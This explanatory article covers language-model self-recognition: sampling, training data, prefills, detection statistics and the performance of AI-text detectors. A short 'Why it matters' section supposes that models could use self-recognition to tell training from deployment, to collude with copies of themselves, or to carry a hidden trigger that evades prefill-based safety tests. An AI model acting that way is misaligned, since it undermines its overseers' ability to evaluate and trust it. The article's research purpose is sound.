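# Can language models tell their own sampled text from human text, and why it matters

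## What does it mean for a model to tell its own text from human text?

A large language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. To write, it draws one piece at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process with the longer text. Its input therefore includes what it has already written in a conversation, mixed with text from users, documents and other programs. Self-recognition is the ability to tell text the model itself produced this way, called sampled text, from text by anyone else. Researchers look for this ability in models' answers, internal activity and behaviour. They disagree about how much of it models have, partly because "telling" can mean several things.

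### Predicting and sampling

Models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

*How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a simple example. A sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and" could easily continue with "overcast" or "grey" but hardly with "sugary", and the model uses a random number to choose between the two likely words. The second column shows invented probabilities for a hypothetical vocabulary of only five words.

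| Next word | Plain sampling | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.8 | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| overcast | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| wet | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| bright | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 2.53 |
| sugary | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 3.91 |

Plain sampling, which *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) calls ancestral sampling, draws from the model's unmodified probabilities. The methods in the other columns change the probabilities before the draw. A model computes a raw score u for each token and converts the scores to probabilities by taking exp(u/t), where t is the temperature, and dividing by the sum of exp(u/t) over all tokens. Setting t = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a lower t shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and a higher t makes the probabilities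 more even. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example, "grey" and "overcast" add up to only 0.70, so top-p sampling also keeps "wet".

Truncation of this kind became popular because models give every token in the vocabulary some probability, even tokens that would be absurd in context. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) found that text sampled without truncation from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gradually became incoherent. The paper attributed this to the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, which together came up too often. Searching for the most probable continuation instead produced bland text that repeated itself. The paper proposed top-p because the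 number of reasonable next words varies from one to hundreds, so no fixed k suits every position.

Sampling settings matter for authorship. Text drawn at temperature 0.5 comes from the model, but not from the probabilities the model assigned. Outsiders cannot always control these settings. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets temperature, top-k or top-p can fail with an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026.

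Three quantities describe how well a model predicts a text. A token's surprisal is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, −ln P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), measured in nats. Entropy is the expected surprisal of the next token under the model's own probabilities, H = −Σ p ln p, summed over the vocabulary. It is 1.33 nats in the second column. Perplexity is the exponential of a text's average surprisal. An average of 1.33 nats gives a perplexity of 3.8, which is about as unpredictable as a choice among four equally likely words.

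Under plain sampling, the expected surprisal of each token equals the entropy of the prediction it was sampled from. At temperature 0.5 the two are no longer equal, because the average surprisal, still measured against the second column, falls to 1.14 nats. A human writer does not draw from the table, so the two quantities need not agree on human text. Such a mismatch is one possible signature, meaning a statistical regularity that distinguishes a model's sampled text from human text or from another model's.

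### Whose text a model reads in training

Here, a model "reads" a text only in the sense that it takes the text as input. Most developers disclose little about what their models read in training. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released the data for every training stage of a family of open models, so anyone can check whose text the models read at each stage.

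Pretraining adjusts the model to raise the probability it gives to each next token in a fixed collection of text. Olmo 3's collection had 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, along with academic PDFs, computer code and mathematics. People wrote most of it, and its web data stops at the end of 2024. A model that starts pretraining now will be trained on a good deal of text by earlier models. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. Their figure counts pages before developers filter them, so the share of training tokens may be quite different.

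The next step in training Olmo 3 is a shorter "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens, which adds a large amount of text from other models. About 57.5 billion of those tokens come from sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic. These include web pages on mathematics that Alibaba's Qwen3 rewrote and quiz questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini made from Reddit threads. A model that has been trained to predict text in this way, but not yet trained as an assistant, is called a base model.

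Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict example replies to users' requests. Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before answering, was trained on about 2.3 million examples, with replies mostly from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. In preference training, the model is then trained on pairs of replies to the same request, which raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. For Olmo 3 Think, the better replies came from Qwen3 32B and the worse ones from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B.

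Olmo 3 Think learns from its own text only during reinforcement learning. The model samples several answers to a problem, a checking program or a judge model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Ettinger and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0 with no truncation, and the answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens. They ran their benchmark tests at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, so the model's own text in training still had different statistics from the text it produced in those tests. Training recipes vary between developers, but Olmo 3 shows that a model can learn most of its style from other models before it trains on any of its own text, which complicates the idea of a model's "own" style.

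### Roles, prefills and on-policy text

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each labeled "user" for the person or "assistant" for the model. The label doesn't show who actually wrote the text. In Anthropic's standard interface for programmers, the customer's software sends the earlier turns with each request, and it can include assistant turns that the model never produced. If the last turn is an assistant turn, the model continues from where it ends. Anthropic's example is a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the sun, followed by an assistant turn that reads "The best answer is (", so that the model only has to supply the letter.

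A prefill is text that someone else inserts into the model's turn. Programmers used prefills for everyday purposes. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommends an opening brace to make the model skip its preamble and output structured data, and a character's name in brackets to keep it in role. Anthropic has since restricted the practice. According to its release notes, a prefill can cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. From November 2026, a request to Claude Fable 5.2 fails if the programmer edits an earlier message and then sends back a block of the model's reasoning from a later turn.

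The model keeps no separate record of what it wrote. In a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the internal state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. The same tokens in the same order produce the same state, apart from rounding, whether the model sampled them or a programmer pasted them in. So a model can recognise a prefill only from the text itself, for instance by comparing the actual tokens with its predictions.

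The usual terms for this distinction come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. A language model's policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. On-policy text is text that the model itself sampled in the present context, and off-policy text is everything else. Text that a model wrote can therefore become off-policy when it is moved to a different context. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) took the opening of a model's answer to a request to describe haggis and placed it after a request to think of any food. The model had written those words, but they were now off-policy because, after the new request, it might have been about to discuss pizza. Models that work as agents alternate between reading on-policy text, such as their own plans and commands, and off-policy text, such as files,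 search results and program output.

### Four meanings of "telling"

Saying that a model can tell its own text from human text may mean that the text carries information about its author, that the model's internal activity reflects this information, that the model can report it, or that the model acts on it. Each claim needs its own experiment, because one can be true when the next is false.

Statistical tests can show whether a text contains information that distinguishes a model's writing from a human's, without asking the model. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) measured perplexity with Llama3-8b-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, and found that the model's own texts had substantially lower perplexity than human texts in all four datasets. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), which compared summaries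 of news articles, found largely the reverse for Ministral-3-8B-Instruct, with the human summaries tending to be more predictable. Besides the regularities that sampling leaves unintentionally, developers can add a pattern on purpose. The watermark that Anthropic announced in August 2026 replaces the ordinary random numbers in sampling with numbers that depend on a secret key and the preceding words, so anyone with the key can check a long enough passage for the pattern.

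Researchers study what a model registers internally by recording its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and training a simple classifier on them. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, such a classifier separated models' own summaries from human ones well, even when the summaries were very short. This shows that the information is available inside the model, but not that the model uses it. G. and Lindsey, for example, found clear internal traces of the model's current entropy, yet shifting the activations along those traces barely changed the output.

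A model's reports of authorship are the most direct evidence and the hardest to interpret. In Ackerman and Panickssery's tests, the chat model could tell its own writing from human writing, while the base model Meta had built it from did no better than guessing. The chat model's answers correlated only weakly and inconsistently with perplexity, and in most comparisons it would have scored higher by relying on perplexity alone. Other studies disagree about whether models can report authorship. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts one study that found some ability with another in which models chose whichever answer seemed best, regardless of who had written it.

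A model that can tell its own text from other text when asked may not use that ability otherwise. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) replaced assistant turns in existing conversations with text from other sources. When asked about the replacement, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an AUROC of 0.80, meaning that it scored a random replaced turn above a random original one 80% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. When the task was only to continue the conversation, models almost never mentioned the replacement. A model's output may also change with authorship while its reports do not. G. and Lindsey found that post-trained models' predictions have three to four times lower entropy on on-policy text than on off-policy text. In the model they examined most closely, different internal mechanisms produced this effect and the stated verdict "prefilled", so a model that doesn't mention a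 replacement may still be affected by it.

Under all four meanings, it is easier for a model to tell its own text from a human's than from another model's, because it can do the first just by detecting that a text sounds like a chatbot. When Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed all texts to the same length, their model could still tell its own text from people's, but it lost most or all of its ability to tell its own from other chat models'. They suggest that similar post-training makes such models sound alike. Olmo 3 was trained on other models' replies, which gives some idea of how that happens. Success against human text alone is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognize its own style.

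A model can also predict text easily without identifying it as its own. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct assigned a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 to having written its own one-sentence summaries, and close to zero for human ones. It answered that it had not written Shakespeare or the Declaration of Independence, which it had memorised and predicted with very low entropy. But it claimed its base model's summaries about as readily as the ones it had written itself.

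### Why it matters

Safety researchers often test a model by giving it a history they wrote, such as one in which it has already started to cheat or one with reasoning it never produced, and watching what it does next. If the model's behaviour depends on who wrote the history, these tests may not show how it behaves in use, when it wrote the history itself. G. and Lindsey raise this problem for training and evaluation with prefills, though they also point out that a model that notices inserted text could resist attackers who use it. Ackerman and Panickssery worry that models could use self-recognition to tell training from deployment, or to collude with copies of themselves. A more specific conjecture is that the signature of sampled text could work as a hidden trigger, so that a model behaves one way when it continues human text and another when it continues its own. Tests that use only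 text the model didn't write would miss the second behaviour.

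## How much evidence of its origin can sampled text carry?

Anyone who knows a model's next-token probabilities can check how well a text fits them. How strongly the fit indicates the text's origin depends mainly on how long the text is and how far the model's probabilities differ from those of human writers.

Let q be the probability a model gives to each possible next token, given the preceding text. Let p be the probability that a human writer would continue with that token at the same point. Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025) point out in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* that any process that produces text has such probabilities, even if the writer doesn't work word by word. So p is well defined, although nobody can write it down.

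### Surprisal minus entropy

At each position, take the surprisal of the token that actually came and subtract the entropy of the model's prediction:

d = −ln q(x) − H(q)

Under plain sampling, the expected surprisal equals the entropy, so d averages zero. In the weather example, where the entropy is 1.33 nats, "grey" scores 0.92 − 1.33 = −0.41 and "sugary" scores 3.91 − 1.33 = +2.58. Weighted by their probabilities, the five scores sum to zero. The same holds at every later position, whatever the model has written so far, so the running sum of d fluctuates without drift. This makes it a martingale, whose steps need not be independent of each other.

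The sum still varies by chance. In the weather example, d has a standard deviation of 0.58 nats, so the average of d over n similar positions has a standard deviation of 0.58/√n, or about 0.06 nats after 100 tokens. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) proved in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* that the average approaches zero for any long text a model samples, even if the text's statistics change along the way. Radvand and colleagues proved that, for finite texts, the probability that the average differs from zero by more than a chosen tolerance falls exponentially with length. Their guarantee covers the worst case and is very loose. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a tolerance of 0.1 nats, it requires several million tokens to guarantee a probability below 5%. With the spread in the weather example, about 130 tokens would be enough.

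On human text, the expected value of d is

H(p, q) − H(q) = KL(p‖q) + H(p) − H(q)

Here H(p, q) = −Σ p ln q is the cross-entropy, the average surprisal of human tokens under the model's probabilities. KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p and is positive unless the two are identical. If human writers are at least as varied as the model's predictions, the sum drifts upwards whenever p and q differ. If they are less varied, H(p) − H(q) is negative and can cancel the divergence.

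Suppose a writer ends the weather sentence with "wet" 60% of the time and "grey" 40% of the time. The average surprisal is 0.6 × 1.61 + 0.4 × 0.92 = 1.33 nats, the same as the model's entropy, so the sum has practically no drift, even though this writer uses "wet" three times as often as the model and never writes "overcast".

Pretraining makes such cancellation likely. If the average surprisal of human text were higher than the model's entropy, raising the temperature would improve the model's predictions, and if it were lower, a lower temperature would help. (The drift is exactly the slope of the average surprisal with respect to 1/t at t = 1.) Pretraining reduces average surprisal and can rescale the model's raw scores, so it pushes the average drift on its training text towards zero, even where the model is wrong about individual words. Post-training optimizes for other objectives and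 can undo this balance.

The balance holds only on average, and single texts can fall on either side. Mudireddy and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on an article from *Harper's Magazine* and found an average surprisal several standard deviations above the entropy. They counted only the 100 most probable tokens at each position when computing entropy, which may have widened the gap. Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* had an average surprisal several standard deviations below the entropy, because the model had memorised them. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.99 to the right word and 0.01 to one alternative. The entropy is 0.056 nats, but the right word has a surprisal of only 0.010. In sampled text, the alternative would turn up about once in 100 tokens, and its surprisal of 4.6 nats would raise the average to the entropy, but in the book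 it never turns up.

Deviations can also cancel within one text. Kempton, Rozanova and colleagues (2026), in *DMAP*, found that human news text tended to use less likely tokens than text sampled from OPT-125m, a very small model, but used the least likely 5% of the model's predictions much less often than sampled text would. The first tendency raises average surprisal and the second lowers it. Radvand and colleagues therefore must assume a minimum gap between cross-entropy and entropy to guarantee few false alarms. Without that gap, their test could attribute a human text of any length to the model.

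### The likelihood ratio

Someone who knew p as well as q could compare the two directly, by adding up the log-likelihood ratio over the tokens of the text:

L = Σ ln [q(x) / p(x)]

L gains an average of KL(q‖p) nats per token on the model's own text and loses an average of KL(p‖q) on human text. Neither quantity can be negative, so these average changes accumulate across tokens instead of cancelling, and they are zero only where q and p are the same. In the weather example, a single "overcast" would rule out the writer who uses only "wet" and "grey". By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same rate of false alarms detects more of the model's text than a test based on L.

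By Bayes' theorem, reading the text multiplies the odds that the model wrote it by exp(L). Suppose the model and a human are equally likely to be the author before the text is read, and L grows by 0.05 nats per token when the model is the author. Odds of 100 to 1 require L = ln 100 ≈ 4.61, which takes about 4.61/0.05 ≈ 92 tokens on average.

Individual texts vary widely around that average. When two distributions differ only slightly at each token, the variance of L is about twice its mean. At 92 tokens the standard deviation is then about 3.0 nats, and L is still negative for about one in 15 of the model's texts, so the evidence favors a human author. The number of tokens needed also depends on the starting odds. If only one text in 100 comes from the model, L must be another 4.6 nats higher to give the same confidence, which takes 184 tokens in all. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives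 a similar example for a detector that correctly classifies about 95% of human texts and 95% of AI texts. When 1% of essays are AI-generated, only about 16% of the essays it flags are AI-generated.

*Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (Varshney, Keskar and Socher, 2020) used the same reasoning to relate a model's quality to how easily its text can be detected. If the false alarm rate is fixed and tokens are independent, the chance of missing a model's text falls roughly as exp(−n KL(p‖q)) over n tokens, where p is the distribution of human text and q is the model's. KL(p‖q) is the cross-entropy minus the entropy of human language, and the model can change only the cross-entropy. A model that predicts human text better therefore leaves less evidence per token. This applies most directly to base models, which are trained to predict human text. Training an assistant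 moves q towards particular kinds of replies, which can make the model more useful and its text easier to tell from human writing.

### What a lower temperature adds

Changing the sampling settings leaves evidence of its own, and finding it doesn't require p. Suppose that at every position a model gives one token a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2. Their surprisals are 0.223 and 1.609 nats, and the entropy is 0.500. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to 0.941 and 0.059. Measured against the original probabilities, the average surprisal is now

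0.941 × 0.223 + 0.059 × 1.609 = 0.305 nats

so the running sum of d falls by about 0.196 nats per token. Under plain sampling, d would have a standard deviation of 0.555 nats here, and the sum over n tokens one of 0.555 √n. The shortfall grows in proportion to n and the spread only to √n, so the expected shortfall reaches three standard deviations after 73 tokens. Plain sampling would produce a sum that low in only about one text in 700.

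Text that a model samples at low temperature fails the test even though the model wrote it, because the statistic only measures how well the tokens fit the exact probabilities used in the calculation. The statistic can't distinguish this text from a memorised book, since the surprisal of both falls below the entropy. Someone who knows the temperature can repeat the calculation with the adjusted probabilities, which removes the drift on the model's text.

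Even a model that had learned human writing perfectly could be detected if its sampling were altered. Suppose human writers chose between the two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, so that q = p. Text sampled at temperature 0.5 would then carry an average of 0.081 nats of evidence per token that it was not human, and even odds would reach 100 to 1 after about 57 tokens. Kempton and colleagues found that several well-known studies of detectors reported plain sampling when a software library had by default limited the choice to the 50 most probable tokens, so some of the evidence in those texts may have come from the truncation.

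### The limit on any detector

If q equals p and nobody alters the sampling, the model produces every text exactly as often as human writers do, and no test can do better than guessing. When the two sources differ, the best possible performance depends on the total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute difference between the two sources' probabilities for each text. TV is 0 for identical sources and 1 for sources that never produce the same text. Schnell shows that when a text is equally likely to come from either source, the smallest possible error rate is (1 − TV)/2.

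Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a matching limit on AUROC:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At any threshold, the share of AI texts a detector catches can exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most TV. Plotting the first share against the second therefore gives a curve that lies at most TV above the diagonal and never exceeds 1. The bound is the area under the highest such curve.

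| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Lowest possible error rate, even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 5% |

If the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text is 0.2, even a perfect detector would score a random AI text above a random human one at most 68% of the time. Using a detector to accuse people requires a much larger TV. For example, catching 90% of AI texts while flagging only 1% of human ones requires a TV of at least 0.89.

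Sadasivan and colleagues argue that detection will get harder as models improve, because better models imitate human text more closely. Their estimates of TV for four sizes of GPT-2 fell as the models grew. Estimating TV over whole texts is impractical, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. This simplification can only hide differences, not create them, so the true distances could be much larger. The experiment tested only base models, which are trained just to predict text, so it is weak evidence about assistants.

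Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that TV grows with the amount of text the detector receives. For example, if a social media account's posts are independent samples from one source, the TV between human-written and model-written collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as posts accumulate. In their analysis, the number of samples needed grows as 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single sample, so halving that distance quadruples the number. Samples that depend on each other, such as posts on one topic, carry less new information, so the detector needs more of them.

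The bound and the reply are both correct, as the example of 0.05 nats per token shows. For a single token, Pinsker's inequality limits TV to 0.16 and therefore AUROC to about 0.65. Over 92 tokens, using the same approximation for the spread of L as before, the best AUROC is about 0.98. Current models produce such long reasoning that even a tiny difference per token could be enough to distinguish their text from human text. At 0.001 nats per token, a 10,000-token answer from Olmo 3 Think would carry 10 nats of evidence, or odds of about 22,000 to 1.

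Schnell points out that extra text can't make the best test worse, but the test's errors approach zero only if the new text keeps adding evidence. When people and models would almost certainly write the same next token, as in a familiar quotation or standard lines of code, q and p are almost equal and the text adds almost no evidence. The amount of evidence in a text therefore depends more on how many real choices it contains than on its length.

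### What the model itself can work out

A model reading a text computes its next-token distribution q at every position, so it has what it needs to calculate surprisal and entropy. Experiments on its activations could test whether the network actually combines them. The model can check whether a text fits its own predictions, but without the human distribution p it can't calculate the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better a human author would explain the text.

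Such a check can still be more thorough than an average of d. Kempton and colleagues' method places the possible next tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, with the most probable first, and gives each a length equal to its probability. In the weather example, "grey" covers 0 to 0.40, "overcast" 0.40 to 0.70 and "wet" 0.70 to 0.90. The method then picks a random point within the segment of the token that appears in the text. If the model sampled the text plainly, the points are independent of each other and spread evenly along the line. The writer who uses "wet" 60% of the time, and whom average surprisal fails to distinguish from the model, would put 60% of the points between 0.70 and 0.90, where the model's own text puts 20%. A chart of all the points together can still miss some differences, because an excess in one context can cancel a shortage in another.

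A good fit to q, the model's distribution, isn't enough to give the odds that the model wrote a text, because a human text may fit q just as well. How likely that is depends on p, the distribution of human text. This is a particular problem for a base model, because its best estimate of p is q itself. If it uses that estimate, the likelihood ratio is always 1.

For a post-trained model, the base model could stand in for p. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a detector on this idea in *Alignment Imprint*, starting from the log ratio of the probabilities that an assistant and its base model give to a text. Their proof that this improves on an earlier detector assumes that human and AI text are, on average, equally predictable to the base model. Kempton and colleagues' results make that assumption doubtful, because ChatGPT's text was unusually predictable to OPT-125m, a base model, while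 human text was surprising to it. The method also needs both models' predictions, but an assistant in use computes only its own.

There is also no single p to estimate. Schnell notes that a mathematician proving a lemma and a child writing in an exam choose words with different probabilities, and that someone writing in a second language may prefer familiar, predictable phrases. The same text might therefore give a model strong evidence against one kind of human author and almost none against another.

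The model may also lack the prompt that produced the text. When it continues its own turn in a conversation, it can see the user's request, and its predictions match the ones it sampled from unless someone has changed the sampling settings or removed part of the context. It only has to start the sum where its own turn begins, because the user's words would add their own drift. If someone pastes the same text into a new conversation and asks who wrote it, the predictions no longer match, as with the answer about haggis that researchers moved to a different request.

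Let q₁ be the model's probabilities with the prompt and q₀ its probabilities without it. If the model tests the text using q₀, the expected gain in L per token falls from KL(q₁‖p) to

KL(q₁‖p) − KL(q₁‖q₀)

When the second term is larger than the first, the model's own text looks more like a human's. Surprisal minus entropy has a similar problem, because each unexpected turn in the text raises the sum. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) compares a text's perplexity with its cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to another model. An unusual subject can raise both, so comparing them may cancel part of the effect. A model reading alone can't make this comparison because it has no second model.

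Leaving out the prompt would lower L by only a limited amount if q₀ were a correctly weighted average over all the prompts that might have led to the text. If the real prompt had a probability of one in a million, the loss would be at most ln 1,000,000 = 13.8 nats, however long the text was. At 0.05 nats per token, an extra 276 tokens would make up for that. Most of the loss would come early, since most of what the prompt asked for is clear from a few sentences about haggis. No model's predictions are a perfect average, so the real loss can be higher, and a short text in a new conversation may not contain enough evidence to make up for it.

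## What signatures does sampling leave in real text?

Sampled text becomes recognizable for several reasons. Whoever runs the model may have changed the sampling settings, the model's predictions can shift as its own output fills the context, and post-training gives assistants a distinctive style. Most detectors respond to a mixture of the resulting signatures, so a high detection rate doesn't show which ones a detector picked up.

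### Detectors based on likelihood

Some detectors need no examples of AI text. They run an ordinary language model over a text and check how well the model's predictions fit it. DetectGPT makes many small changes to the text and measures how far its probability drops, on the theory that sampled text lies near a local peak in probability and human text doesn't. Fast-DetectGPT skips the rewriting and compares each token with the alternatives the model could have sampled at that point. When a single model does all the scoring, the result is the running sum of surprisal minus entropy with its sign reversed, divided by its standard deviation. Binoculars uses two models, q and r, and computes

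B = Σᵢ [−ln q(xᵢ)] / Σᵢ Σᵧ r(y) [−ln q(y)]

The denominator is the cross-perplexity, the average surprisal under q of tokens sampled from r. A low ratio counts as evidence that the text is AI-generated.

Wu and colleagues compared these detectors in April 2026. Averaged over five test sets, DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, while Fast-DetectGPT reached 0.82 and Binoculars 0.84. On texts by GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.95 and Binoculars 0.97. Even on these texts, Fast-DetectGPT caught only about half of the AI texts at a threshold that falsely flagged 0.5% of human texts.

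All three detectors assume that people choose unlikely words more often than models do. Sampling settings can make that assumption true or false.

### Sampling settings

Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, took 2,000 human texts from 11 domains. For each one, Llama-3.2-3B, a small base model from Meta, wrote 37 counterparts from the same prompt. One used plain sampling, and the other 36 used six values each of temperature, top-k, top-p, two other truncation methods, and a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. The detectors scored the texts with the same model and its instruction-tuned version, which should make detection easier. The human texts had an average perplexity of 14.3.

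| Setting | Average perplexity | Binoculars AUROC | Fast-DetectGPT AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.993 | 0.947 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 11.1 | 0.945 | 0.873 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 612 | 0.020 | 0.369 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 14,476 | 0.002 | 0.167 |
| Top-p 0.7 | 3.9 | 0.998 | 0.960 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 10.4 | 0.973 | 0.890 |
| Top-k 50 | 16.0 | 0.954 | 0.866 |
| Top-k 1,000 | 73.7 | 0.636 | 0.756 |
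| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 108 | 0.071 | 0.444 |

The Binoculars detector was nearly perfect at a temperature of 0.9. At 1.1, its AUROC fell to 0.002. Its scores still separated human and AI texts, but in the opposite direction, so in almost every pair it rated the AI text as more human. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding a second threshold to flag unusually high scores. That wouldn't help Fast-DetectGPT at a repetition penalty of 1.05, where the scores of human and AI texts overlap almost completely.

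Low temperatures and strict truncation also make text repetitive. Dubois and colleagues measured how many words a passage runs before repetition pushes the share of distinct words below 72%. The average was 95 words for human texts. For the model's texts, it was 28 at a temperature of 0.5 and 24 at a top-p of 0.3. A top-p that low is close to greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token.

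Across the sampling settings, Binoculars' AUROC fell as the entropy of the model's predictions along the text rose (correlation −0.91), but it had almost no correlation with the total variation distance between the altered and original probabilities (−0.06). A setting that distorts the probabilities more therefore doesn't necessarily make the text harder to detect. Strict truncation, for example, distorts them severely but keeps the text predictable, and these detectors rely on predictability.

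A classifier can handle all of the settings if it has been trained on examples of them. Dubois and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model that researchers often use for classification, on a mixture of all 37 configurations, and it reached at least 95% accuracy on every one. When it had seen only temperatures below 1, its accuracy on higher temperatures was 63%. The classifier's accuracy also fell, to 72% on average, when the researchers replaced the BBC articles among the human test texts with news from other outlets, so it had partly learned to recognize one collection of human text.

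Sampling settings are hard to identify from text without access to the model's probabilities. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify the decoding method behind replies from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. It distinguished greedy decoding from plain sampling only 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and picked the right temperature out of five 38% of the time, where guessing gives 20%. Instruction tuning probably contributes by concentrating most of the probability on one token, which the model will then usually pick at any temperature.

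The task is much easier with access to a model's next-token probabilities. Kempton and colleagues tested whether text from Llama 3.1 8B could be plain samples from Mistral 7B, a similar base model from another company. After 10,000 tokens, the fit was so poor that plain samples from Mistral would have less than a one in ten billion chance of producing it. A model reading its own text also has access to its probabilities, which gives it an advantage over Sun and colleagues' classifier.

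At a temperature of 1.1, perplexity rises more than you would expect from the change in any single draw. In the weather example, which has only five possible words, that temperature raises the average surprisal by only 0.03 nats. Real vocabularies have far more unlikely tokens, and each one the model draws becomes part of the context for the next prediction.

### Drift in long texts

Under plain sampling, a base model's text can also drift until the model finds it harder to predict than human text. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) found in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* that GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on real web text but 61.2 on its own long generations, a difference of 0.95 nats per token. They also proved that a low error per token doesn't prevent this drift, because the largest possible gap in entropy grows with the square root of the text's length.

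Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, repeated the measurement on newer base models with up to 72 billion parameters. Each model received 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a short story or a solution to a programming problem, and continued for up to 1,024 tokens. Average surprisal stayed level or fell slightly over the course of the human originals, while entropy kept rising over the models' own continuations. Larger models drifted about as fast as smaller ones on Wikipedia passages and stories, but more slowly on code.

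Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model that derails whenever it produces a token it saw only once in training. If the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α, and training covers m tokens, the chance of producing such a rare token falls as

m^(1/α − 1)

For code, α is about 1.5 and the exponent is −1/3, so a thousand times more data makes derailing ten times rarer. For the stories, α is about 1.1 and the exponent is −0.1, so the same improvement would take ten billion times more data. Cao and colleagues measured the exponents in real models using model size instead of data, and found averages of about −0.3 for code and −0.05 for prose. The newer model families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, improved somewhat faster on prose than older ones, with an exponent of about −0.13. Cao and colleagues suspect that midtraining on cleaner, less varied text helped,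 but most developers don't publish enough to check.

The running sum of surprisal minus entropy can't reveal this drift, because surprisal and entropy rise together. Detecting it requires tracking entropy itself and comparing it with entropy on human text of the same kind. Difficult human writing could produce a similar rise.

The upward drift in entropy may be absent or reversed in the models most people use. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowers entropy, as a lower temperature does, and raises surprisal on human text. In the largest models they tested, entropy on the model's own text was below its average surprisal on human text. This agrees with the finding that post-trained models' predictions have several times lower entropy on text they sampled themselves. Rising entropy is therefore a signature of plainly sampled base models, and a detector that looked for it in an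 assistant's replies could misclassify them.

### The style of assistants

Post-training leaves a signature that even simple methods can find. In *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024), McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues detected AI text in five datasets with classifiers that used only short word sequences and parts of speech, and that also worked on kinds of text they hadn't trained on. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) compared human texts with texts that GPT-4o and several versions of Llama 3 wrote from the same prompts. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?*, the models used present participial clauses, as in "the river rose, flooding the fields", two to five times as often as people did. Instruction-tuned models differed most from people.

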